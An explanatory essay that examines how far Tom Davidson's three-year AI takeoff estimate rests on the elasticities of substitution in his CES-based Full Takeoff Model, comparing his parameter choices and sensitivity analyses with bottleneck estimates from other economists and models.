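# Does Tom Davidson's fast AI takeoff result depend on assumed elasticities of substitution?

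## How Davidson's model works and where substitution enters

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do a modest share of human intellectual work to AI that can do all of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated how long this would take in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He used the Full Takeoff Model, an economic simulation in which AI progress, investment and output reinforce one another. In the median run, takeoff lasts about three years.

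Critics object that this speed comes from an assumption about how far plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce inputs, whether work AI cannot yet do or equipment it cannot replace. If scarce inputs limit research and output more than Davidson assumed, the same advances in AI would accelerate progress less, and takeoff would last longer.

### A distance divided by a speed

Davidson defines takeoff time as the number of years between when AI could readily automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak is one. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adopting the AI and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also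 be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task. Takeoff time therefore concerns what AI could do, and does not require that anyone has deployed it or that GDP has changed.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Training AI that can do every cognitive task takes more effective compute than training AI that can do 20% of them, and Davidson calls the ratio between the two amounts the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). His best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight orders plausible. In the central scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks after a training run of 10^32 operations and all of them after 10^36, both counted at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms.

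The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. That quantity is a product of three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

so the growth rates of the three add up. With rising human investment alone, a simple version of the sum comes to about half an order of magnitude a year, and four orders take eight years. The Full Takeoff Model handles human investment in more detail, with some extra bottlenecks, and the figure lengthens to about 12 years. Once AI takes over part of the research and production, it falls to about 5.

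Elasticities of substitution determine how much AI labour adds to research and output, so the objection applies to the reduction in takeoff time from 12 years to 5. If AI labour added nothing, takeoff at Davidson's central settings would still take about 12 years, not several decades, because people would keep buying chips and hiring researchers.

The acceleration comes from a feedback loop. More effective compute allows a bigger training run, which produces AI that can do more tasks. It also allows more copies of the AI to work on each task already automated. Both effects increase the software research, hardware research and ordinary production done each year, and all three raise effective compute again. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe the hardware part of this loop, in which better AI automates more tasks and speeds up hardware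 progress, which makes compute cheaper and leads to better AI.

Production has the weakest link to takeoff time. It matters because a larger economy spends more on chips. If automation lifts GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, Davidson adds the same four percentage points to the growth of spending on training. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind the summary, calls this conservative because AI labour in a real economy would probably be steered towards chip manufacture. Even a severe physical limit on GDP would therefore affect takeoff time only through spending on chips.

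### The CES function

Substitution enters where the model combines inputs. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes the model's core as three constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* traces the elasticity, σ, to John Hicks in 1932 and Joan Robinson in 1933. σ is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that goes with a one per cent change in the rate at which one can replace the other. A high σ means that more of one input readily makes up for less of the other.

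With two inputs, K and L, the function is

Y = (α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on K and ρ, the substitution parameter, is another way to state the elasticity: σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1 the inputs replace each other perfectly. At ρ = 0 the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = K^α·L^(1 − α), with σ = 1. Below zero the inputs are complements, and as ρ falls without limit, output comes to depend on the scarcer input alone.

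The Cobb-Douglas case is the boundary between cases where raising one input alone can increase output without limit and cases where it can't. With α at 0.5 and K held at 1, raising L from 1 to 1,000 multiplies Cobb-Douglas output by about 32, and raising L to a million multiplies it by 1,000. At ρ = −0.5, raising L to 1,000 multiplies output by only 3.8, and no further increase in L can bring the multiple above 4. Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study automation, call inputs that limit output in this way weak links.

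The simulation in the *Takeoff speeds report* uses CES functions with ρ below zero. The report's chapter on automation uses Cobb-Douglas to keep the algebra short, so readers can easily think the results rest on that form. In the chapter's version, research input is L^(1 − f)·C^f, where L is human labour, C is effective compute and f is the share of tasks that AI does. If effective compute grows by 100% a year and human input by 25%, AI becomes the larger source of growth once f passes 25%. A footnote gives about 35% as a more realistic threshold, after a rough allowance for bottlenecks. How far below zero to set ρ in the simulation is a matter of judgement, and *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, lets users set the strength of complementarity between AI and human inputs.

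The same chapter shows that there are two places for substitution. With capital included, its equation for world output is

Y = K^α·(L^(1 − f)·C^f)^(1 − α)

The bracket contains all cognitive work, human and artificial, and K is physical capital. Inside the bracket, AI output on automated tasks substitutes for human output on the remaining tasks. Outside it, cognitive work as a whole substitutes for capital, or for computing power in software research. We can call the limit on the first substitution the task bottleneck and the limit on the second the equipment bottleneck. People arguing about "the" elasticity in the model often conflate these bottlenecks, which have different parameters and behave differently as automation proceeds.

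### The task bottleneck

Suppose an economy has many equally important cognitive tasks and, for now, no machinery. People spread one unit of labour evenly over the tasks, and output is 1. Then AI takes over a share x of the tasks.

The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour as before. AI produces at least as much on its tasks as those workers would have, since otherwise automating them would be unprofitable. At a minimum, then, output on every task rises by the factor 1/(1 − x), and so does total output. This minimum gain does not depend on ρ, because no task's output becomes scarce relative to the others. It does depend on workers changing tasks without delay, which Davidson lists among the model's simplifications.

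AI can then go further, since adding copies is cheap. Let its output on each automated task be a. The CES function gives

Y = (x·a^ρ + (1 − x)·(1/(1 − x))^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, a^ρ shrinks towards zero as a grows, and the first term drops out. What remains is

Y = (1 − x)^(1/ρ) · 1/(1 − x) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

This is the ceiling on output if AI labour on the automated tasks were unlimited. Davidson gives the formula, and his best guess of ρ = −0.5 makes the exponent 3. The table shows the factor by which output could rise for other values of ρ.

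| ρ | σ | 20% of tasks automated | 50% automated | 75% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 3.8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| −0.5 (best guess) | 0.67 | 2.0 | 8 | 64 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 4 | 16 |
| falling without limit | 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |

The bottom row also gives the minimum effect, 1/(1 − x). Even a critic who assumes no substitution between tasks has to accept that output doubles when AI does half of them. The dispute at that stage is over whether output grows by a factor of 2, 8 or something in between, and real economies would fall short of 8. At ρ = −0.5, if AI produces ten times as much per automated task as people produce per remaining task, output rises to 4.6 times its original level. If AI produces a hundred times as much, output rises to 6.6 times that level.

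In the table, the best guess for ρ and the strictest case give results that differ by less than a factor of two at the start of takeoff, when a fifth of tasks are automated, but by a factor of 16 when 75% are automated. A lower elasticity therefore has most of its effect late in takeoff, when the simulated acceleration is strongest.

The same formula applies to research, with "research done per year" in place of output. A cap on research input limits only how fast knowledge accumulates, whereas a cap on GDP limits how much the economy can produce. With an eightfold increase in research input, researchers do up to eight years' work every year for as long as the increase lasts. Diminishing returns reduce the gain, because each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the one before.

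### The equipment bottleneck

Now bring the machinery back. Davidson assigns a fixed share of tasks, α, to capital, and neither people nor AI can do them. Set capital and cognitive work at 1 each, so that output is 1, and let cognitive work W grow while capital stays put:

Y = (α + (1 − α)·W^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ negative, the second term again vanishes as W grows, and the ceiling is α^(1/ρ).

The *Takeoff speeds report* sets α at 0.5 for GDP, reasoning that about half of world income goes to cognitive labour, and at 0.3 for hardware research. In the summary, Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AI labour with no extra capital would raise GDP about 6 times and the pace of hardware research about 100 times. Setting α^(1/ρ) equal to those ceilings gives a ρ of roughly −0.4 for GDP and −0.25 for hardware research, or elasticities of substitution (σ) of about 0.71 and 0.80. A footnote in the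 longer report puts the GDP ceiling at about 4 times instead of 6, which would correspond to ρ = −0.5. With either ceiling, σ is below 1, so a fixed capital stock limits GDP however much AI labour is added.

The gap between the two ceilings is based on a thought experiment. Billions of copies of the best human minds, running at a hundred times human speed, could plausibly speed up research a great deal, but with technology held fixed, they could not increase the supply of goods and services by nearly as much. The capital share α also contributes to the gap. At ρ = −0.25, the ceiling is 16 when α is 0.5 and 123 when α is 0.3.

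What counts as capital therefore matters. The model has no separate category for physical labour, so every task is either cognitive or done by machines. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on the work, asks for an early statement that limits in robotics enter through a higher capital share. Someone who expects robots to lag far behind language models should therefore raise α, whether or not they also lower ρ.

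The two bottlenecks compound. Suppose AI does half of all cognitive tasks in unlimited quantity. Total cognitive work then rises eightfold, the most it can when ρ = −0.5. Under the second formula, with the values implied above, that rise multiplies GDP by only 2.3 and the pace of hardware research by only 3.8.

In software research, capital is the physical computing power that researchers need to run experiments. Davidson accepts that a limited supply could hold back software progress, but he gives no ceiling to compare with the 6 and the 100. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats this limit inconsistently. Its main text assigns a constant fraction of software tasks to physical compute, but according to one footnote, the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from experiments, and according to another, capital's share of software tasks is zero.

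The value of ρ matters a lot here because the ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches zero. With an illustrative compute share of 0.3, the ceiling is 11 times at ρ = −0.5, 123 times at −0.25 and about 170,000 times at −0.1. A value close to Cobb-Douglas therefore imposes no limit in practice. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a later contribution, describes the debate over compute bottlenecks as a debate about the value of ρ, in which participants generally agree that ρ is negative and a value closer to zero means a faster takeoff.

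### At full automation

As x approaches 100%, the ceiling 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ)) rises without limit for every negative ρ. At full automation, the task bottleneck disappears because no human task remains to limit output. The bottleneck can still slow the approach to full automation, which is when takeoff time ends under Davidson's definition.

In practice, an economy may never reach that point. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* notes that regulation could prevent some tasks from being automated, or that customers might prefer a person to do them. In models like this one, the task with the slowest productivity growth would then determine the long-run growth rate, although partial automation could still produce a temporary burst of growth.

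Full automation leaves the equipment bottleneck unchanged, because α is the same whether humans or AIs do the thinking. The bottleneck governs how far progress can accelerate afterwards. For hardware, the *Takeoff speeds report* tests whether research by AI would feed on itself by checking whether (1 − α)·r exceeds 1, where r is the number of times hardware efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. With α at 0.3 and r at about 5, the product is 3.5, well above 1. But the test assumes the Cobb-Douglas version of the model. With ρ below zero, each further increase in AI labour adds less to research as capital becomes the scarce input, and an acceleration that relies on a fixed stock of capital has to stall somewhere below the ceiling.

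More capital raises the ceiling proportionally, and a faster-growing economy accumulates capital faster. In software research the scarce input is chips, so the value of ρ there determines how far AI could improve its own algorithms before it needed more chips.

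## What Davidson's sensitivity analyses show

Davidson replies that the Full Takeoff Model already includes the bottlenecks critics ask for, so its takeoff is slower than it would be under Cobb-Douglas. When AI automates a task, output on that task rises and the task becomes less important to further growth, which economists call a Baumol effect. If AI multiplied the supply of therapists by 100, the price of therapy would drop, and the value of the industry would rise much less than 100-fold.

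Davidson also chose values of ρ that limit GDP much more tightly than they limit research, and most of the acceleration during takeoff comes from research on AI software and hardware. Severe bottlenecks in housebuilding or health care are therefore weak evidence about takeoff time, unless AI research has them too.

This is a good answer to the objection that the model ignores bottlenecks, but it doesn't settle whether the modeled bottlenecks are strong enough. The thought experiment about fast copies of the best minds is weak evidence for a particular elasticity. The simulations help because they show how much the result depends on the elasticity chosen.

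### With and without automation

In the 12-year version of the best-guess run, AI improves but does none of the research or production. Human investment still grows quickly. Once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its potential. From then on, Davidson assumes that world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, hardware research spending grows by 17% a year, and human labour in software research grows by 25% a year. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

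Automation then shortens takeoff to about 5 years. Elasticities that act through automation can therefore move this scenario only between roughly those two figures, unless a critic assumes more substitution than Davidson did. Davidson does not draw this inference himself. Someone who expects a 30-year takeoff needs another reason, such as a larger effective FLOP gap or slower investment.

The task bottleneck probably can't cover even that range by itself. Davidson compares the simulation to a toy model in which crossing the gap means travelling along a line from 1 to 0, which takes one second at constant speed. Suppose that position on the line is the share of research tasks people still do, u, and that speed is proportional to research input. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, the ceiling formula makes the speed 1/u^n, where n = 1 + 1/(−ρ). The journey then takes

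time = ∫₀¹ u^n du = 1/(n + 1)

The time is a quarter of a second at ρ = −0.5, Davidson's best guess, and a third of a second at ρ = −1. Under the harshest assumption, no substitution between tasks, it is half a second, which is twice the best-guess time but still half the time without automation.

These fractions don't convert into years, because the calculation leaves out diminishing returns and equipment. It also assumes that automation speeds up spending on training runs as much as research, which is far too generous. But it suggests that a critic who wants to get most of the way back to 12 years must also assume the equipment bottleneck. If research needed machines or chips in fixed proportion to cognitive work, extra AI labour would add nothing without more of that equipment.

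### The parameter ranking

Davidson also tested the parameters one at a time. For each he chose a "conservative" value, which makes takeoff slower, and an "aggressive" value, which makes it faster. The instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code that this research group wrote for the project, describe the procedure. The program moves one parameter between its two extremes, keeps all the others at their best guesses, and sorts the parameters by the resulting difference in takeoff length. Davidson drew up this order of importance from the analysis:

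| Rank | Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirements | Effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | How much less is enough for 20% of tasks |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty | How much faster research goes when research effort doubles |
| 4 | Software returns | How far algorithms improve for a given amount of cumulative research |
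| 5 | Relative ease of automating AI research | How far automation of AI research runs ahead of the wider economy |
| 6 | Bottleneck from unautomated tasks in research | How much AI speeds up research when it can do only some of the tasks |
| 7 | Cap on the trade-off between training and running AI | How far longer "thinking" can make up for a smaller training run |

The elasticity matters, but five other inputs matter more. The two most important determine how far AI has to advance. The third and fourth determine how much progress a given amount of research produces, and a sceptic about acceleration might do better to argue about those. If doubling research effort produces much less than double the progress, abundant AI researchers help less, however well they substitute for people.

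The parameter ranked sixth covers the task bottleneck in research only. The seven don't include the corresponding parameter for GDP, which is consistent with its weak link to takeoff time. They also don't include any parameter for the equipment bottleneck, although the toy calculation suggests that this bottleneck could matter a good deal if it is assumed to be severe enough.

This ranking also depends on how wide a range Davidson tries for each parameter. His range for the effective FLOP gap is wide, so that parameter can change the result a lot. A parameter can rank sixth because the model responds weakly to it, or because its conservative and aggressive values are close together. Someone who thinks Davidson's conservative ρ is still too optimistic can therefore accept the whole ranking and still object to that value. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this a "superficial"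 sensitivity analysis and puts more emphasis on the Monte Carlo.

### The Monte Carlo

Davidson ran a Monte Carlo analysis, running the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs to find the spread of results. For each parameter, he put half the probability between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each half.

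The draws were correlated. If spending on software research grew fast in a run, spending on hardware research usually did too. High training requirements tended to go with a large effective FLOP gap and with slower growth in investment. Davidson suspects he made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes. He also redrew any combination implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research.

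The results below give takeoff time in years. The first two rows include only runs that reach full automation by 2100.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Lower training requirements (median 10^31 operations) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own overall judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

Davidson's summary also gives the 90th percentile as about 11 years in one place, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 3.6 years, apparently from another version of the analysis. Neither difference affects the overall result much.

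Takeoff takes about 3 years in the median run, compared with 5 in the best-guess run, and elasticities account for none of the difference. Redrawing the implausible combinations lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which shortens takeoff to about 4 years. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy removes roughly another year. If automation shortened the median run by the same factor as it shortened the best-guess run, a three-year takeoff would take about seven years without it. This is only a rough guide, because a small gap leaves less time for automation to build up, and rising spending alone can cross much of it.

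Davidson samples each parameter only between its conservative and aggressive values, so none of the 10,000 runs uses a ρ below the conservative one. (The instructions for Epoch AI's code instead treat those values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, which would put a tenth of the draws outside the range, but Davidson doesn't describe the published analysis that way.) The long takeoffs come from unfavourable combinations of values within his ranges. The 90th percentile therefore doesn't represent the view of someone who believes in strong bottlenecks, and the runs don't show how much longer takeoff would be with an elasticity he ruled out.

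Davidson's overall judgement has a longer tail for other reasons. He expects takeoff to be generally about 30% longer than the simulation implies, because companies will need time to start using AI in their own research, move people to new tasks and gather data. He also adds about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities.

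### Parameters that move together

The external reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to varying one parameter at a time, which measures each parameter's effect with all the others at their defaults. If that effect is larger or smaller at other plausible settings, and the differences don't cancel out, the resulting ranking of parameters is misleading.

There is good reason to think this happens with ρ. In one of Davidson's examples, AI can already automate 40% of research tasks when it can automate 20% of tasks in the economy. Under the ceiling formula, unlimited AI labour would then multiply cognitive input to research by up to 4.6 if ρ = −0.5, and by up to 1.7 if tasks can't substitute for each other at all. If AI could automate only 20% of research tasks, those limits would be 2.0 and 1.25. The choice of ρ therefore matters more at the start of takeoff if AI research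 is relatively easy to automate, and how easy it is to automate is the fifth parameter in the ranking.

The parallelisation penalty, by contrast, makes the assumed elasticity matter less, and a strong enough penalty makes the dispute about it fairly unimportant. Suppose that doubling research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, with λ below 1. At 50% automation, the ceiling on research input is 8 at Davidson's best guess for the elasticity and 2 with no substitution. This fourfold difference in input becomes a 2.6-fold difference in the pace of progress if λ is 0.7, and a 1.7-fold difference if λ is 0.4.

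The penalty's effect also depends on the other parameters. A comment on *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* describes changing the penalty from 0.7 to 0.1 under different presets, which had even larger consequences when the other parameters were at their conservative values. These results concern the date at which AI can do everything, so they don't show how takeoff time would respond, but they show that testing the penalty only at the default settings isn't enough.

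The reviewer suggests two remedies. One is to vary a parameter while averaging over the plausible values of all the others, which would estimate its effect across the range of scenarios instead of in a single one. The other is to compute the correlation between each parameter and takeoff time across the Monte Carlo runs. Unlike the first measure, the correlation would also reflect the influence of other parameters that tend to move with the one in question. The reviewer wants both measures for pairs of parameters too, which could show, for example, whether a low ρ lengthens takeoff mainly when the FLOP gap is large.

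Some of these parameters should probably change together, because the same fact about the world would affect several of them. If companies find it hard to fit AI into their work beyond the easiest tasks, that would be a reason to lower ρ in research and widen the FLOP gap, and perhaps also to doubt that firms would pay for AI that thinks for a long time. Even the direction of an effect can depend on which other parameters change. Widening the gap alone, with the requirements for full automation unchanged, brings full automation forward in the model, since AI starts to help with research earlier. But full automation comes later if the gap widens from 10^4 to 10^7, ρ in research falls from −0.5 to −1.25 and the trade-off with thinking time is switched off.

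If the economy keeps creating important tasks that AI can't do, Davidson suggests lowering ρ and including those tasks in the training requirements. That changes the parameters ranked sixth and first together, but the ranking is based on varying each one separately, so it can't measure their combined effect. *GATE*, which adds the cost of quickly expanding computing power and other capital, lets users change the returns to research and the requirements for full automation along with complementarity.

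### How the model spreads out the tasks

Another explanation is that the result depends mainly on the assumed spread of task difficulty rather than on substitution. ρ determines how much a given amount of automation speeds up research. The amount of automation at each moment depends on where the tasks lie on the scale of effective compute, and the model's code sets their spread with a simple rule. It takes the seventh root of the effective FLOP gap as a unit, then places each level of automation a set number of units below the requirement for full automation. 50% automation is four units below, 20% is seven and 5% is nine and a half.

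A wider gap above 20% therefore also spreads out the compute requirements of the easier tasks below it. The table compares the best guess with a case in which the hardest tasks need a thousand times more effective compute and the requirement for 20% of tasks stays the same.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Full automation at 10^36 | Full automation at 10^39 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
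| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

In Davidson's model, making the final tasks harder to automate also makes the first 5% of tasks more than ten times easier. The world then wakes up to AI about two and a half years sooner, and investment starts to climb earlier. It is hard to see why learning that the hardest tasks are harder than expected should have this effect. Davidson argues that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched below it too, so a change in one spread is some evidence about the other.

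An alternative version of the code ties the tasks below 20% to the 20% requirement alone and moves the 50% mark much closer to full automation. With the harder final tasks, takeoff then lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6, although ρ is unchanged. In a scenario where one algorithmic trick takes AI almost directly from 20% to 100%, the same edit adds only about a tenth of a year to a takeoff of around nine months. The spread of tasks can therefore matter, but mainly when the gap is large. Its effect of a little over two years in the first scenario is too small to explain the fast result by itself.

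The reviewer objects more to the size of the gap, which is probably the model's most important input in the reviewer's view, and argues that Davidson set it too low. Several of his lines of evidence, such as the differences in ability between language tasks, give only a minimum for the gap. The reviewer thinks Davidson should use the largest minimum instead of averaging these figures with lower estimates from brain size. If the framework is right, the reviewer expects a slower takeoff than the model predicts, but still thinks takeoff may well be faster because a new algorithmic trick could make the whole framework irrelevant. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once the largest training run has reached its maximum share of the world's chips. At that rate, each order of magnitude added to the gap adds about two and a half years to takeoff,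 whatever the value of ρ, before accounting for the speedup from automation.

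## The case for stronger bottlenecks across the economy

Many economists expect AI to raise growth slowly because they think the least improved tasks in production limit total output. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these limiting tasks.

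Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They model output as a CES combination of many tasks. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, which makes ρ about −2.33, compared with Davidson's −0.5.

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for choosing an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. The first comes from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. When capital gets cheaper, firms use more of it on tasks that machines already do, and they also automate more tasks. The measured elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, so it should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. If these are upper limits, Davidson's 0.67 looks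 too high on most of them, but they don't establish 0.3 as the right value either.

The second reason is that the share of US business income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. One would expect a fall with an elasticity below 1, but the size of the fall is weak evidence about the exact value. If computers had kept doing the same tasks while their output grew tenfold relative to GDP, their share would have dropped to about 0.02% with an elasticity of 0.3, and to about 1.4% with Davidson's. The actual fall was much smaller, presumably because computers kept taking on new tasks.

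### What US history implies

To fit the model to US data, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

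On these figures, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, would have been 87% lower. Better machines on a fixed set of tasks would soon have added little to output, because the weak links, the tasks people still did, would have limited it.

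The same accounting also tests the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.3, it implies that people's improvement at their own tasks and every other source of productivity growth together subtracted at least 0.1 percentage points a year from growth. With 0.5, they subtracted at least 0.9 points. Extending the calculation to Davidson's 0.67 gives a loss of roughly 2.5 points a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe.

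But halving the automation rate brings that figure back to about zero. The historical record is therefore evidence against Davidson's elasticity only if ChatGPT's estimates are about right, and Jones and Tonetti call this step a "heroic measurement".

### The growth path

To project future growth, they add research to the model. New ideas make machines more productive, so firms automate more tasks, output rises, and the economy spends more on research. Because research takes a fixed share of output, it faces the same bottlenecks as everything else. Davidson, by contrast, lets automation of AI research get ahead of automation in the wider economy.

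In the first of Jones and Tonetti's two versions, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth (19% in the January 2026 draft). In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless there are tasks that only people can ever do.

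Both versions use an elasticity of 0.3. The authors try other values in the historical accounting and in a simpler exercise in which AI has unlimited productivity at cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP. In that exercise, output would rise by just under 20% with an elasticity of 0.3, 50% with 0.5 and about 240% with 0.75.

These gains are smaller than the ones from Davidson's ceiling formula because the exercise holds output on all other tasks fixed, so the displaced workers contribute nothing. This assumption is separate from the elasticity. If the workers and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks, output there would rise by a factor of 1.5, and the total gain with an elasticity of 0.3 would be nearly 80%. The real gain would fall somewhere in between, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician. The full growth model lets workers move.

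### Bottlenecks inside research

Takeoff time depends much more on research than on GDP, so a model of research is a closer test. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research progress using the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit progress. He represents this last factor with θ, which is the same parameter as Davidson's ρ, and mostly sets it at −1.

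Machines of all kinds account for roughly a third of research spending. With θ at −1, making all of them infinitely productive at their current tasks would speed up research by a factor of only 2.25. If AI does half of those tasks and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges does the rest, making only the AI infinitely productive would speed up research by a factor of 1.44.

Progress speeds up far more when AI also takes over people's tasks. With unlimited machine productivity, taking over a quarter of human research tasks makes research 4 times faster, and taking over 90% makes it 225 times faster. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over slightly more than half of these tasks, however capable it is. If AI takes over 80%, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that speedup.

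The same formula gives a threshold for other elasticities. With Davidson's −0.5, a tenfold acceleration becomes possible once AI has taken over about 30% of human research tasks. With Jones and Tonetti's −2.33, the threshold is about 70%. A stricter elasticity therefore delays the acceleration until AI has automated more tasks, but research still speeds up dramatically before AI can do everything.

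The best evidence for −1 is an earlier study in which Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. But they estimated it by comparing teams with different members, and a team held back by its weaker members may not behave like a project in which AI does some of the tasks.

Benjamin Jones also argues from experience. Computers can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that θ is negative, but it does little to narrow down its value. If such calculations made up 5% of research spending, making them free would speed up research by 17% with θ at −0.5 and by 11% with θ at −1, a difference nobody could detect in the history of economics.

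He adds that bottlenecks apply a second time across fields, because slow progress in one field limits what the economy gains from fast progress in another. This affects GDP much more than takeoff time.

### Substitution in GATE

Epoch AI's model, *GATE*, has a default ρ of −0.65 between labour tasks, which is much closer to Davidson's value, and users can choose anything from −5 to −0.2. The default comes from a meta-analysis by Knoblach and colleagues, who put the long-run elasticity between capital and labour in the US economy at 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI converted both ends to ρ and took roughly the midpoint. Averaging the elasticities first would have given 0.66, or a ρ of −0.52, which is almost exactly Davidson's value. Jones and Tonetti's argument implies that an elasticity between capital and labour is too high to use for tasks.

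Equipment is also a weaker constraint in GATE than in Davidson's model. GATE combines labour with physical capital through a Cobb-Douglas function, so a fixed stock of machinery never caps output.

With half of all tasks automated, the ceiling on labour input ranges from 2.3 times to 64 times over the values of ρ that GATE users can choose. The ceiling also depends on whether workers can change jobs. By default they move freely, and the ceiling is 5.8 times. Under GATE's other setting they can't move at all, and it falls to 2.9 times. Lowering ρ to about −1.9 while workers still move freely would reduce the ceiling by the same amount.

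Even with its bottlenecks, *GATE* produces growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Epoch AI considers the model's numbers much less reliable than its qualitative patterns. With the default settings, for instance, the simulated world immediately puts 20% of its output into AI development.

GATE can't show how bottlenecks in research would affect takeoff, because AI doesn't do any research in the model. Hardware and software improve when people spend money on them, so a lower ρ slows AI progress only by leaving less output to invest.

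### What happened when programmers adopted AI

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined the problem more directly, in software development. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would be using AI without the researchers knowing. To check the method, they applied it to coding tools without AI and compared some results with field experiments.

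The effects shrank at each step towards a finished product. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code). They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions, in which each stage combines human effort with the previous stage's output. The best-fitting elasticity is 0.25 (ρ = −3). This implies a stronger bottleneck than any other central estimate here, and it comes from a kind of work that resembles AI research more than most of the economy does.

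The rise in releases alone can't identify the elasticity. If developers' time is unchanged, a 30% rise is consistent both with unlimited AI output on 54% of the work and ρ at −3, and with unlimited AI output on 12% of the work and ρ at −0.5. The authors narrow this down by using the whole sequence of stages, so their estimate depends on how they model the stages and where they assume AI helps.

Commits and releases are also imperfect measures of work and output. If AI encourages people to make smaller or less useful commits, the 180% increase in commits overstates how much more work they did. The 30% increase in releases understates the growth in output if each release now contains more improvements. Either error would make the two kinds of work look harder to substitute than they are. The developers had also only recently adopted the tools, and teams might reorganise their reviewing and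 testing later.

The study is good evidence that a large increase in one kind of AI output can produce a much smaller increase in finished work. It is weaker evidence that the elasticity is 0.25, and even weaker evidence that it would be 0.25 in AI research, where the final output is a better algorithm.

### The values compared

The table converts these values to Davidson's scale. The last column applies his ceiling formula, assuming that AI labour is unlimited on half of all tasks and that displaced workers can move to other tasks.

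| Source | ρ | σ | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, loosest setting | −0.2 | 0.83 | 64 times |
| Davidson, best guess | −0.5 | 0.67 | 8 times |
| *GATE*, default | −0.65 | 0.61 | 5.8 times |
| Benjamin Jones | −1 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| Jones and Tonetti | −2.33 | 0.30 | 2.7 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | −3 | 0.25 | 2.5 times |
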